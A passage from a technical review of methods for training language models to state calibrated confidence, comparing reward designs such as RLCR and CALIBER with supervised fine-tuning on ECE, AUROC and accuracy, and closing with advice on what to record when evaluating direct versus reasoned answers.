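Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence score within its reasoning. They penalize this score when the answer is wrong, and penalize any difference between the two scores when the answer is right. Their method lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points compared with the ordinary reward, less than RLCR did for each of the three models. On other kinds of task, its ECE was between 0.16 and 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for RLCR.

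The extra penalties make honest confidence no longer the best choice. If both have a weight of 1, the reward is highest when the model states

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

which is 58% for an answer with a 70% chance. This push towards caution may offset the overconfidence that usually appears on unfamiliar tasks, and could explain part of the gain there. The reward also never checks the reasoning itself, only the final answer.

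Guo, Gu and colleagues used a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model's confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones.

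The same researchers trained another version to write a marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable, so that a program could look up information before the model answered. Without the marker, a right answer earned 5 points and a wrong answer lost 2. With the marker, a right answer earned 3.5 points and a wrong answer lost none. If the marker does not affect the answer, writing it gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. With a classifier deciding when to act on the marker, this version flagged 88% of its wrong answers, compared with 15% before training.

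Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each GSM8K training question and used the share that were correct as the target confidence. They trained the model only on the confidence number, not on the reasoning or the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE on the test questions fell from 0.207 to 0.057, while AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and accuracy from 68.7% to 71.3%. Responses were about a quarter longer, and the model checked its work more often when its confidence was low.

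Much of the fall in ECE did not depend on correct confidence labels. When Jang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, ECE still fell to about half its original value, only 0.05 higher than with the correct labels. The model could apparently get much of this improvement just by stating lower confidence. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that it learned which of its answers were more likely to be wrong, but the paper doesn't report AUROC for the random labels.

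### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues argue that the chance of solving a question and the chance that one finished answer is right need different training targets. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. For each question, the model writes 32 responses. The target for the first number is the share of the 32 that are right, and the target for the second is 1 or 0, depending on whether that one response is right:

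$$R = \text{correct} + \text{format} + \bigl[1 - (q_{\text{before}} - \text{share right})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (q_{\text{after}} - \text{correct})^2\bigr]$$

Here "correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0, and the format term rewards a response that a program can read. In one example, the model had to find how many people each flu patient infected per round if 196 people had the flu after two rounds. It began with 80% confidence but set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the answer had to be a whole number. It then answered 14, when the correct answer was 13, and lowered its confidence to 30%.

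The researchers trained two models on mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods. ECE and AUROC are calculated from the confidence stated after answering, except in the third row.

| Training | ECE, 7B model | AUROC | Accuracy (%) | ECE, 30B model | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9 | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3 |
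| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6 | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8 |
| Confidence after, with both targets mixed | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9 | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7 |

For the smaller model, CALIBER cut the best earlier ECE by about half, but accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the ordinary reward. For the larger model, its lead in ECE was negligible. ECE is not enough on its own, as the third row again shows. In the larger model, confidence stated before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but barely indicated which answers were right.

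CALIBER's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR. RLCR also lowered that model's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.8%, a much larger drop than on the mathematics problems, while CALIBER lowered it only to 58.0%.

To test whether the targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. ECE on unfamiliar questions was higher with the swapped targets in all six comparisons. But for the larger model, the swapped version spent 400 of its 500 training steps on the first stage, while CALIBER spent 100, so the schedule may account for some of the difference. For the smaller model, both versions used the same schedule, and the swapped targets worked slightly better on the mathematics problems.

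The larger model's first estimate was not very useful by itself. On SimpleQA, the model's stated confidence averaged 88% before reasoning, but it got only about 5% of the questions right. After answering, it lowered its confidence to 53% on right answers and 44% on wrong ones, which was better but still far too high overall.

### What to record when comparing direct and reasoned answers

A person comparing the two ways of answering should put every question to the model both ways and save each answer, its confidence and whether it was right. Both sets of confidence values should come from the same kind of reading. It is also worth counting the responses that a program could not parse, since leaving them out can change both accuracy and ECE. From these records, the person can calculate:

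- **Accuracy for each way of answering**.
- **ECE for each**, with the same bins, and average confidence minus accuracy.
- **AUROC for each**.
- **ECE and AUROC on questions where the two answers agree**, with the number of such questions.

Published studies often include either the same-answer comparison or AUROC, but not both. Fu and colleagues left out AUROC, and Xiong and colleagues left out the same-answer comparison.

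Developers can also use the results to choose a remedy. If reasoning raises ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged or better, a separately fitted temperature may be enough. If AUROC falls, rescaling will not restore the lost information, so the developer needs a different confidence signal, such as agreement among several chains, or further training. Developers who fit a temperature should fit it on separate questions and report the figures before and after.

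Results from small tests can be misleading. With 200 questions and 75% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3 percentage points, and AUROC depends on only 50 wrong answers. The same-answer comparison includes even fewer wrong answers.
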